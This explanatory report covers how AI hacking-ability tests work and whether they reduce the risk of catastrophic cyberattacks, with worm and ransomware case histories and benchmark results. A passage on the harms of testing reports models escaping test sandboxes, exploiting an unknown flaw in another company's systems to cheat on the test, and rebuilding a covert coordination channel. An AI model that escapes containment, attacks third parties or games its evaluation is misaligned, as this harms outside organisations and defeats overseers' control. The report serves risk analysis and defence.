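# How tests of AI hacking ability affect the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks

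## What do AI cyber evaluations test, and what is a catastrophic cyberattack?

An AI cyber evaluation is a controlled test of how well an AI model performs hacking tasks, such as finding flaws in software or using those flaws to break into a computer. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests, usually before releasing a new model, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They test because a model that can find a flaw in a program can help the owner repair it or help a criminal use it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, cites AI companies' own security analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations.

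Tests of AI hacking ability make a very large attack less likely only if people act on the results. A developer can hold a model back or give it to defenders first, and people can fix the flaws the model finds and install the fixes.

### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not permit. One of the best-known examples existed for years in the part of Microsoft Windows that lets computers share files over a network. For one type of incoming message, Windows miscalculated how much memory to set aside. Anyone who could send the machine a suitably built message could write past the end of that memory and run their own instructions in the core of the operating system.

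Analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) found the error and wrote an exploit for it. An exploit is code, or a procedure, that makes use of a vulnerability, and this one has the name EternalBlue. According to press reports it took the agency nearly a year to develop. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the research organisation GovAI, put the cost at very roughly $100,000 to $1 million in 2012 dollars; they had to guess how many people worked on it. The NSA then used EternalBlue in secret for at least five years. All that time the flaw was a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability that attackers can use before the vendor has a fix. (The vendor has had zero days to work on the problem.)

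Someone who finds a flaw and wants it fixed normally follows coordinated disclosure. They report it privately to the maintainer (the company or volunteers responsible for the code) and publish the details only after a fix is out or a set period has passed, often 90 days. The maintainer triages the report, which means checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. At some point the flaw gets a CVE number, a standard public identifier, so that people can tell they mean the same flaw. The flaw behind EternalBlue, for example, is CVE-2017-0144. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the CVE list, and large vendors issue numbers for their own products.

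It got that number through a less orderly process. The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that someone might have stolen the tool, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. From then on the flaw was an n-day, meaning that it was public and had a fix, but attackers could still use it against any system that had not installed the fix. Installing the fix, called patch deployment, is up to the owners of the machines and can take far longer than writing it. Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw, since they can compare the old code with the new. In this case they did not need that help, because on 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the exploit on the internet, free to download.

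### The tests

Halstead and Righetti point out that finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate skills. Robbing a company takes other skills as well. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends writing out the full sequence of steps an attacker must complete and identifying which ones currently hold attackers back. It also suggests considering whether to base the tests on those steps. In practice, evaluators use about half a dozen kinds of test.

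Capture-the-flag exercises come from human hacking competitions. The organiser hides a short string of text, called the flag, that a player can reach only by solving a security puzzle, such as breaking a weak cipher or getting past a website's login page. The model scores by submitting the flag, so a script can mark the exercise. The exercises are cheap to run and make models easy to compare. They are also small, and each is designed to be solvable.

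Other tests use flaws that real programs once had. The evaluator gives the model the code from before the fix, often with a short description of the flaw, and the model has to produce an input that makes the old version fail but not the repaired one. A script can grade this too. The weakness is that the flaw and its fix may be in the model's training data, since both have been public for some time.

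Controlling a program is much harder than making it crash. In exploit-building tests, the model is given a flaw and a running copy of the program, with or without a modern system's defences, and must make the program do something forbidden, such as open a protected file. Building exploits has become harder for people over the years. EternalBlue was a single exploit, but Halstead and Righetti, drawing on a Google report, think that matching its power would now probably take a chain of three or four.

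Evaluators build simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test how well a model can attack a whole organisation. A range is a set of connected machines with user accounts, some carelessly stored passwords and a target, such as a database, several machines away from where the model starts. The model is scored on how far it gets. Many ranges have nobody defending them, so a model can score well even if its activity would be easy to detect.

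When a model searches real code for flaws, nobody knows the answer beforehand. The evaluator points the model at the current version of a web browser, for instance, and people triage whatever it reports. The process is slow, and the results are hard to score because nobody knows how many flaws the code contains. But unlike a score on a puzzle, a confirmed finding is directly useful, because it is a zero-day (a previously unknown flaw) that the maintainer can fix.

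Human uplift studies measure how much an AI model improves people's results beyond what they could achieve with the tools they already had. Researchers give the same task to people with and without the model and compare the results. Halstead and Righetti built their risk scenario around an imagined result of this type, in which access to a frontier model lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an exploit roughly as powerful as EternalBlue in three months of full-time work. A real study on that scale would be expensive, and the model could be out of date before the study ended.

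AI developers publish most of the results. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, has a public policy that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Outside testers include the AI Security Institute, its American counterpart (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), and specialist firms such as Irregular. University groups write many of the public test sets that developers and outside testers use.

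### What counts as catastrophic

There is no agreed threshold for a catastrophic cyberattack, and those in use can differ by a factor of a hundred. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm. Under its policy, OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti, who cite both, limited their study to attacks that cost more than $1 billion and asked their survey respondents about attacks that cost at least $10 billion.

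The financial damage from a cyberattack is also hard to estimate. Losses spread from the firms it hits to their suppliers and customers, but some of the lost sales go to competitors. At a single US congressional hearing, damage estimates for SoBig, a 2003 email worm, ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

Perhaps for that reason, most developers define their limits by what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. The Frontier Model Forum describes two that recur across companies. In one, the model gives people with little expertise significant help in carrying out sophisticated attacks. In the other, it carries out an entire attack without human involvement. Nearly every company also treats the ability to discover zero-days as a major marker. Such criteria are easier to test than a dollar figure,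 but they don't specify how much damage would follow, and the Forum concedes that "significant" help has no settled meaning.

### WannaCry, NotPetya and Change Healthcare

WannaCry was a worm, a malicious program that spreads from one computer to the next without the attacker having to break into each. It appeared on 12 May 2017, encrypted the files on the machines it reached and demanded $300 to $600 in bitcoin. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. The worm got into machines using EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix for supported versions 59 days earlier, but the worm still infected more than 230,000 machines within eight hours, many of them in English hospitals. It was programmed to check for a web address of random letters and not to encrypt files if the address responded. About seven hours in, a security researcher noticed this and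 registered the address for a small fee. Otherwise, the attack might have gone on much longer.

Halstead and Righetti put the loss at $1 billion to $4 billion. The lower figure scales up the roughly £6 million that the attack cost English hospitals, using assumptions in which the authors themselves have little confidence. The upper figure assumes that each infection cost as much as one did in the NotPetya attack.

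NotPetya, a Russian operation against Ukraine, followed on 27 June 2017. The attackers tampered with an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, so customers received the worm from their own supplier, which no Windows update would have prevented. Once inside a company's network, the worm spread by using EternalBlue and by stealing passwords from the memory of infected machines to log in to others. Halstead and Righetti write that a patch had been available for one to two months before each worm, but Microsoft had released it 105 days before NotPetya. Installing the patch helped, but a single unpatched machine that held an administrator's password could still let the worm spread to patched ones. The worm displayed a ransom note, but victims had no way to recover their files. A Ukrainian official said that it wiped a tenth of all the computers in the country.

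The best figure for the damage is based on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, the only one Halstead and Righetti could find that explains its method. Crosignani and colleagues added up the $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight firms outside Ukraine. They then compared the revenue of companies further down those firms' supply chains with that of similar companies the worm had not touched, which added $7.3 billion. The total leaves out firms in Ukraine, which had about three quarters of the infections, and it may count sales that only moved to a rival. A cruder estimate, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost GDP, is $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion and think the two worms may be the costliest cyberattacks so far.

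In 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare without using a worm. The company, which belongs to the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. The attack disrupted claims processing for nearly half of US health care transactions, according to RAND's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* (2026). UnitedHealth's chief executive described the attack to the US Senate in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024). On 12 February, the criminals used stolen credentials to log in to a remote-access portal. The portal did not have multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. The intruders moved through the network and copied data, and nine days later they encrypted the company's systems. UnitedHealth cut the connections to Change's data centres to stop the attack from spreading,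 and then had to rebuild much of the network.

This account of the break-in involves no software flaw, so there was no CVE to look up and no fix to install. The missing protection was multi-factor authentication, an ordinary safeguard that UnitedHealth already required company-wide, according to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024). Witty decided to pay the ransom, which Southwick (2024) reported as $22 million. That was less than one per cent of UnitedHealth's costs from the attack in 2024, which Healthcare Dive put at $3.1 billion, after company forecasts of $1.6 billion and then $2.9 billion. The total excludes losses at hospitals and pharmacies. About 192.7 million people were affected, according to the company's July 2025 count, published in the US health department's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*.

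All three attacks caused more than $1 billion in damage. Only NotPetya came near $10 billion, and none came close to OpenAI's $100 billion threshold. Halstead and Righetti think, however, that worst-case versions of the two worms could have reached $100 billion.

Cyberattacks differ in how much they depend on unknown software flaws. WannaCry relied on an exploit that had taken an intelligence agency most of a year to make, so a tool that let ordinary criminals produce such exploits would matter a great deal. Yet by the time the worm struck, the flaw was public and a patch was available, and the victims were those who had not installed it. At Change Healthcare, a stolen password was enough to get in. Meta defines its thresholds by the attacks a model would help bring about. One of them, as the Frontier Model Forum lists it, is the automated takeover of a company network that follows best practice,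 including full patching and multi-factor authentication. Change's portal, which a password alone could open, did not meet that description, and a model well short of Meta's threshold might have been of real help to the attackers.

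## How could a test result reduce large-scale cyber harm?

A test does nothing to reduce harm if the developer would release the model whatever the result and nobody else learns of it. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected benefit of having it when making a choice, and it is zero if the information would not change the choice. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) proves a version of this for firms that monitor an AI system already in use (its example conducts job interviews). If the firm cannot make repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation is worth nothing and the firm loses the money it spent on it.

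### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer has a new model with a 20% chance of being dangerous, meaning attackers could do serious damage with it. If the developer releases a dangerous model openly, the resulting attacks cost society $5 billion. Giving the model only to vetted users cuts that to $2 billion. But restricting access deprives customers and researchers of a useful tool, which costs $1 billion whether or not the model is dangerous.

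Without a test, open release is cheaper on average, at $1.0 billion (20% of $5 billion), than restriction, at $1.4 billion (20% of $2 billion, plus the $1 billion). A perfect test lets the developer restrict only the dangerous models. An imperfect test that catches half of the dangerous models and raises no false alarms also lowers the average cost.

| Average cost, in billions of dollars | Attack losses | Cost of restriction | Total |
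|---|---|---|---|
| No test, open release | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| No test, restricted release | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Perfect test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Test that catches half of dangerous models | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Any test that the developer ignores | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Restricting a model costs $1 billion and saves $3 billion if the model is dangerous, so it makes sense only when the chance of danger is above one in three. A test that raised the developer's estimate from 20% to 30% would not change its decision. This calculation assumes that the developer counts everyone's losses, not only its own. A developer that paid the full cost of restriction but bore less than a third of the attack losses would lose money by restricting even a model it knew to be dangerous.

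### The developer restricts the model

A test result can reduce harm by leading a developer to withhold a model, limit who can use it or train it to refuse attackers' requests. This works if the test reveals the dangerous ability, the developer acts on the finding, and the attackers who lose access have no equally capable alternative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the process can fail early on if evaluators miss a capability or misunderstand its significance, or if other priorities override an accurate result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators first ask what decision the test will inform, then which attack they are worried about, which abilities that attack requires, and at what level an ability counts as dangerous.

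Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put the risk of missing something into a formula. Tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, namely the most dangerous thing anyone has seen it do. Suppose that danger runs along a single scale, that the threshold is at y\* and that the model has reached a higher level y. The chance that the tests fail to show the model above the threshold is then

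P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y,

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at each level of danger. If r is 0.5 throughout (an invented figure), the tests miss a model one unit past the threshold 61% of the time and a model four units past it 14% of the time. So the warning tends to come late. If nobody has built tests for levels above the threshold, r is zero there and the warning never comes. Bova and his co-authors add that competition between developers can starve testing of resources, or stop companies from acting on good results.

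Restricting access to a model also fails if attackers can get what they need elsewhere. In April 2026 Anthropic shared a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, with only about 40 companies. Anthropic said the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). But Australia's signals intelligence agency says cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can reproduce many of those discoveries, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*.

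### Others adopt the test

One company's caution achieves little if a rival releases an equally capable model without testing it. A test can influence more than one release if the rival or an outside evaluator also uses it. They must be able to run the test, it must be relevant to the attack they are worried about, and someone must act on the result.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that a test can inform governance only if its design, scoring and difficulty are clear, and ideally open for others to inspect and improve. *A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to publish such details, though it initially covers only chemical and biological tests. Publishing cyber challenges has a drawback, because later models may have trained on them. *The science and practice of proportionality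 in AI risk evaluations* (2026) considers how well three existing cyber tests fit a single scenario, in which a malicious actor uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source code. It argues that a test can suit that scenario without covering every kind of AI misuse.

### Defenders act on the result

Defenders with access to the model can use it to look for flaws in their own software. They then have to check what it reports, write fixes and get people to install them before attackers find the same flaws. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, worried that companies with access to Mythos would find "more vulnerabilities than they could hope to deal with in the near future", according to Mint's *Anthropic will brief world's most powerful financial watchdog on Mythos AI*, which relayed a Financial Times report.

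Zhang and Esposito's model also applies here. Knowing which of two flaws is worse helps a maintainer who has time to fix only one, but not a maintainer who has no time to fix either. A growing queue of unfixed findings suggests that the shortage is in capacity to repair flaws, and that a better tool for finding them would help little.

Defenders without access to the model can still act on the news. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent software updates as AI exposes old flaws. Organisations that follow this advice may update their machines faster, but those that lack the staff or can't tolerate the downtime won't change anything.

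### Governments act on the warning

Officials can warn organisations that would never read a model's test results, and regulators can press them to respond. After Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the largest American banks. On 15 April, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published a general warning, *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026). Canada's banking regulator emailed bank technology chiefs the same month, according to Stanciuc's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (2026).

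A warning reduces harm only if the people who receive it act on it. The FCA, which regulates British financial firms, joined the Bank of England and the Treasury in warning that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve. The statement introduced no new requirements, but it signaled how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026). Officials may also be unable to check the claim themselves. The Federal Reserve did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos for at least three months after it met with the banks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

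### How testing can do harm

Cyber tests can themselves lead to attacks. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. They exploited a previously unknown flaw, gained higher privileges, moved between systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts the attack and an earlier warning sign. Weeks before the attack, models in training had used shared infrastructure as a channel to coordinate exploits after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks. OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had recreated the channel. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had left their test environments three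 times and attacked other companies' systems (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks*).

Evaluators can respond by isolating their tests more, but a more isolated test is less like a real attack. CSIS accepts this trade-off and says safe tests should not try to reproduce real systems perfectly.

False reassurance could do more damage. If the chance of danger in the worked example were 50% instead of 20%, a developer without a test would restrict every model, and attack losses would average $1 billion. If the developer instead used the test that catches half of dangerous models and released every model that passed, average attack losses would rise to $1.75 billion. The total cost would be $2 billion either way, because the extra losses would equal the savings on restriction, but the people who suffer the attacks would be much worse off.

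Public tests may also help developers build more capable attack tools. CSIS notes that AI training favours skills that are easy to check, and a script can check whether a model has captured a flag or crashed a program. A developer could train a model on these tasks as easily as test it on them.

### What a capability score leaves out

The best-known critique of these tests is that they measure only part of the risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) uses the standard division of risk into how often something happens and how bad it is. A model's score is relevant to how often attacks happen, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. But adoption also depends on whether the tool saves them money, lets them attack more victims at once, needs little expertise and avoids detection. The harm then depends on who adopts the tool, whether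 it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many more people can now carry out attacks.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, although ChatGPT, which writes fluent emails, had been available since November 2022. An industry group that counts attacks saw a gradual increase until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing the emails was probably not what held phishers back, but they acknowledge that slow adoption of language models could also explain the figures.

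Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tried their approach on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were released in 2023 and 2024. They wrote 100 everyday, neutrally worded technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot. Each model answered at least 90% of them and got between a third and just over half right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, lower than the scores alone might suggest, because the help sped up familiar techniques without letting complete novices carry out an attack. They had no measurements of adoption, so this rating was a judgement, and today's models are far more capable than the ones they tested.

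A later review, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), also states that capability tests do not directly measure risk. Another, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or fail rate and ignore severity. Some researchers have tried to fill this gap with quantitative models of attacks and losses.

CSIS proposes a fuller test. It compares an attacker's resources to a ladder and a particular harmful outcome to a gate at some height. Criminals, novices and governments arrive with different parts of the ladder already built, and the question is how many of the missing rungs a model supplies. An evaluation should therefore specify:

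- the harmful outcome, and the threshold for it
- the attacker, and what that attacker already has
- the obstacle that the model removes or weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human work and physical constraints that remain
- whether the same ability could also help defenders

The criminals who attacked Change Healthcare got in with stolen credentials. A model that excelled at finding software flaws would not have helped them get in, because they already had a way in. It might have greatly helped a group that had no credentials and no exploit.

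### Where attacks get cheaper

Defenders also need to know what to do about a score. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) point out that a company can't tell what to buy or change from a high mark for reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Their framework, developed at Google DeepMind, is meant to identify the stages of an attack where AI cuts costs most. For instance, finding a zero-day (a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about) can take an expert months, and that expense has kept many attackers out.

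One framework for testing AI hacking ability covers seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks that use zero-days, chosen from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. It divides each type into stages, from scouting the target to stealing or destroying data, and uses records of past breaches and experts' cost estimates to identify the stages that are hardest for attackers. The framework calls for tests of how far a model reduces the time, skill or effort those stages require. Defenders could then concentrate on the stages that are about to become much easier, rehearse against attacks that use AI at those stages, and check how much harder a new defence makes them.

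In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks that involved avoiding detection and attribution, but on only about 6% of those that involved exploiting flaws. The paper notes that other tests often overlook evasion, and someone who looked only at exploit scores would have missed where this model was strongest. But these are success rates, and estimating how much money or time they would save a real attacker still takes judgement.

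### The case for early warning

Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider an obvious objection to their critique, that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will take up, so evaluators should track many of them and treat a rising score as an early warning. They accept that their own list of factors is incomplete, but answer that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. As a cautionary example, they cite research on images altered to fool AI systems. Thousands of papers followed a 2013 discovery, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda know of no documented case in which criminals used that research's central mathematical technique to cause harm in a working system.

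The reply is still strong, because evidence of adoption by attackers arrives late. It comes mostly from incident reports and threat intelligence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that these sources rarely let anyone say with confidence that AI caused a trend. A defender who waits for proof that attackers are using a capability loses the time to prepare. Regular testing can also reveal a trend that a single score would not show. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested models since November 2023, reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own was doubling every few months.

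How good an early warning needs to be depends on the precaution it is used to justify. Telling banks to install updates faster has few downsides and is useful even if the feared attacks never come, so a rising test score may be enough reason to do it. Withholding a model from the public has much greater downsides, so the developer also needs some idea of who would use the model and for what.

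## How well do test scores predict what a model can do to real software?

A model that does well on short exercises can still fail on a real program. In 2026 the security company Forescout asked eight current models to find the flaw in each of two code samples and to write a working exploit for each of two simple programs. Only two models passed all four small tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Forescout then gave all eight an old version of OpenNDS, software that runs the login page on public Wi-Fi networks, and asked for any flaw that would let an attacker run their own code. Kimi tried five times, and each time it reported a flaw that didn't exist or that nobody could exploit. DeepSeek v3.2, which had failed the first exploit task, found a real flaw on its third try.

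Opus did best, finding real flaws in three of its five attempts. One flaw was previously unknown, and Forescout's analysts had missed it when they searched the code by hand. Five attempts on one program are weak evidence for ranking models, but they are enough to show that results on the small tasks poorly predicted results on the large one.

### Exercises with a known answer

Unlike a capture-the-flag exercise, real code isn't guaranteed to contain a flaw to find. When Forescout tested eight models on real code, four reported only false alarms.

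The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its exercises into four levels of difficulty. No model could solve an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well in a later comparison, averaging 71.4% against 68.6% for Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI cautions that these exercises test one skill at a time.

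A model may also have seen the answer. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, checked transcripts from Cybench, a public set of 40 competition exercises. It found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up the flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which the older o3 had. Evaluators can switch off the internet, but that doesn't remove answers that were in the model's training data. DeepSeek may have seen the answer to Forescout's OpenNDS test in training. The flaw it found already had a CVE number, and it placed the error in a different part of memory from the one Forescout's analysts had identified. The public description of the flaw differs from the analysts' finding in the same way.

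Researchers noticed early on that AI agents did worse on real software than in exercises. *CVE-Bench* (Kang, 2025) tested agents on 40 real web applications with critical flaws. The agents succeeded about 10% of the time when they had to find the flaw themselves, compared with 60% in less realistic tests. Today's models would do far better, but people who relied on the easier tests in 2025 would have badly overestimated the models of the time.

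### From a crash to control of the program

CyberGym is a much larger test, made from 1,507 past flaws in 188 software projects. The model gets a description of each flaw and has to trigger a crash. Scores are now so high that they barely separate the best models. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 74% and treats Mythos as having essentially reached the test's ceiling. The ceiling is below 100% because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and the instructions don't make it very clear that the model must use the flaw described. A model can therefore crash the program through a different flaw and get no credit.

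Many crashes are of little use to an attacker, who usually wants control. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured how far models get between the two. They took 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge, and gave each model the source code, a short description and the fix. V8's usual defences stayed on. The model then tried to reach 16 milestones, which run roughly as follows:

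1. Reach the faulty code.
2. Make the vulnerable version fail where the repaired one does not.
3. Read and write memory inside the fenced-off area where V8 keeps its data.
4. Read and write memory outside that area.
5. Take over the program and run code of the attacker's choice.

A program grades the exploits. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the program hides a random number in memory and checks whether the exploit returns it. This prevents a model from passing just by claiming success.

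The eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox, and it did so on only one flaw. Mythos ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. A test that only checked whether a model could cause a crash would have missed most of the difference between Mythos and the public models.

The type of flaw mattered a lot for the weaker models. Several could make some use of flaws in which V8's WebAssembly component mistakes one kind of data for another. None got that far with flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript, which require the model to work out how several stages of optimisation interact. Mythos succeeded with both.

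Mythos might have memorised some of the exploits, since people have published exploits for V8 flaws. But Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley also works, points out that one of the flaws Mythos exploited, CVE-2024-0519, has no public exploit.

ExploitBench does not test whether a model can find a flaw. Success on it also does not give an attacker full control of someone's computer, because code running in V8 is still inside the browser's own sandbox, a further barrier between a web page and the rest of the machine. The attacker would need another exploit to get through that sandbox.

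### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps per attempt. GPT-5.5 then finished it in two of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts in May and completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten.

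A model's skill at building exploits can differ from its skill at moving through a network. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3, a successor to the model that failed Forescout's OpenNDS test. Kimi K3 did not gain full control with any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20. But it completed The Last Ones, a network test, once in ten attempts. The network result is more relevant to attacks where the intruder already has a way in, as at Change Healthcare.

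The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run network. Nobody is defending it, it has no defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also built in a route to the target. In April AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in.

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy. It has endpoint protection (software that watches each machine for malicious activity), encrypted or signed internal traffic, and no planted attack route. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and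 GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Some of the earlier gaps remained, and AISI accidentally added another. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones:

- No security team, human or AI, responded to the attack.
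- AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A router error let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they did not have to break in from outside.
- The network had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems.

The last of these could make the test harder or easier than real life. Cloud providers add security that a model would have to get past, but careless users and forgotten servers give attackers openings that Zero Energy lacked. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation,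 or that it could evade a capable security team.

There is little public evidence about how the top models would fare against active defence. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that AI attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. Alias Robotics is promoting its own technology, so these figures need independent confirmation.

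### When scores are too low

Evaluators have to stop a test at some point, and models often get further when they can use more tokens (the small chunks of text that they read and write). On The Last Ones, Mythos was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more. A determined attacker could pay for a longer run or have a skilled person steer the model, which the Zero Energy tests did not measure.

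Better tools can also help a model find flaws. After its first OpenNDS tests, Forescout searched the latest version with RAPTOR, an open-source framework that combines Claude with conventional code scanners. RAPTOR raised 72 alerts and dismissed 66 as false. A separate Claude agent then tried to trigger the remaining six on a running copy of OpenNDS and rejected four. The last two were real and previously unknown. But RAPTOR missed the new flaw that Opus had found with a plain prompt, because its scanners could not follow data passing between two programming languages. A score from one set of tools can therefore understate what a model can do, even if those tools are generally better.

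Tools seem to matter less for building exploits. GPT-5.5 gained full control of V8 only when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool, but it did so for just one flaw and had already come close without the tool. Mythos needed no special tools for its 18. Lee and Brumley conclude that extra coaching and better tools mostly save time and money, and that the weaker models don't fail for lack of them.

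A model can also score low because it refuses a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex would not attempt Forescout's exploit tasks, so its failures there reflect how OpenAI trained it to behave and don't establish whether it could do the tasks. To avoid this problem, AISI and CAISI test American closed models with their safeguards off. These scores are closer to the models' full ability, but an attacker using the public version would first have to get around the safeguards.

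Sometimes a model fails a test before reaching the part that matters. In April, Mythos failed the Cooling Tower test because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that this did not show that Mythos was bad at attacking such equipment.

### Tests on real products

FrontierCyber, from the testing firm Irregular, is a set of 226 challenges that use current commercial and open-source products. Each challenge gives a model a goal, such as running code on a server, but nobody has planted a flaw for it to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on these challenges and on two more conventional tests.

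| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Small tasks: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Small tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Small tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real products, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real products, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real products, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real products, elite | 0% | 0% |

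GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly as well as its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on the small tasks, but on real products Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34. The small tasks were almost too easy for Sol, which left little room for Astra to score higher, so a developer relying on them would have missed most of the improvement.

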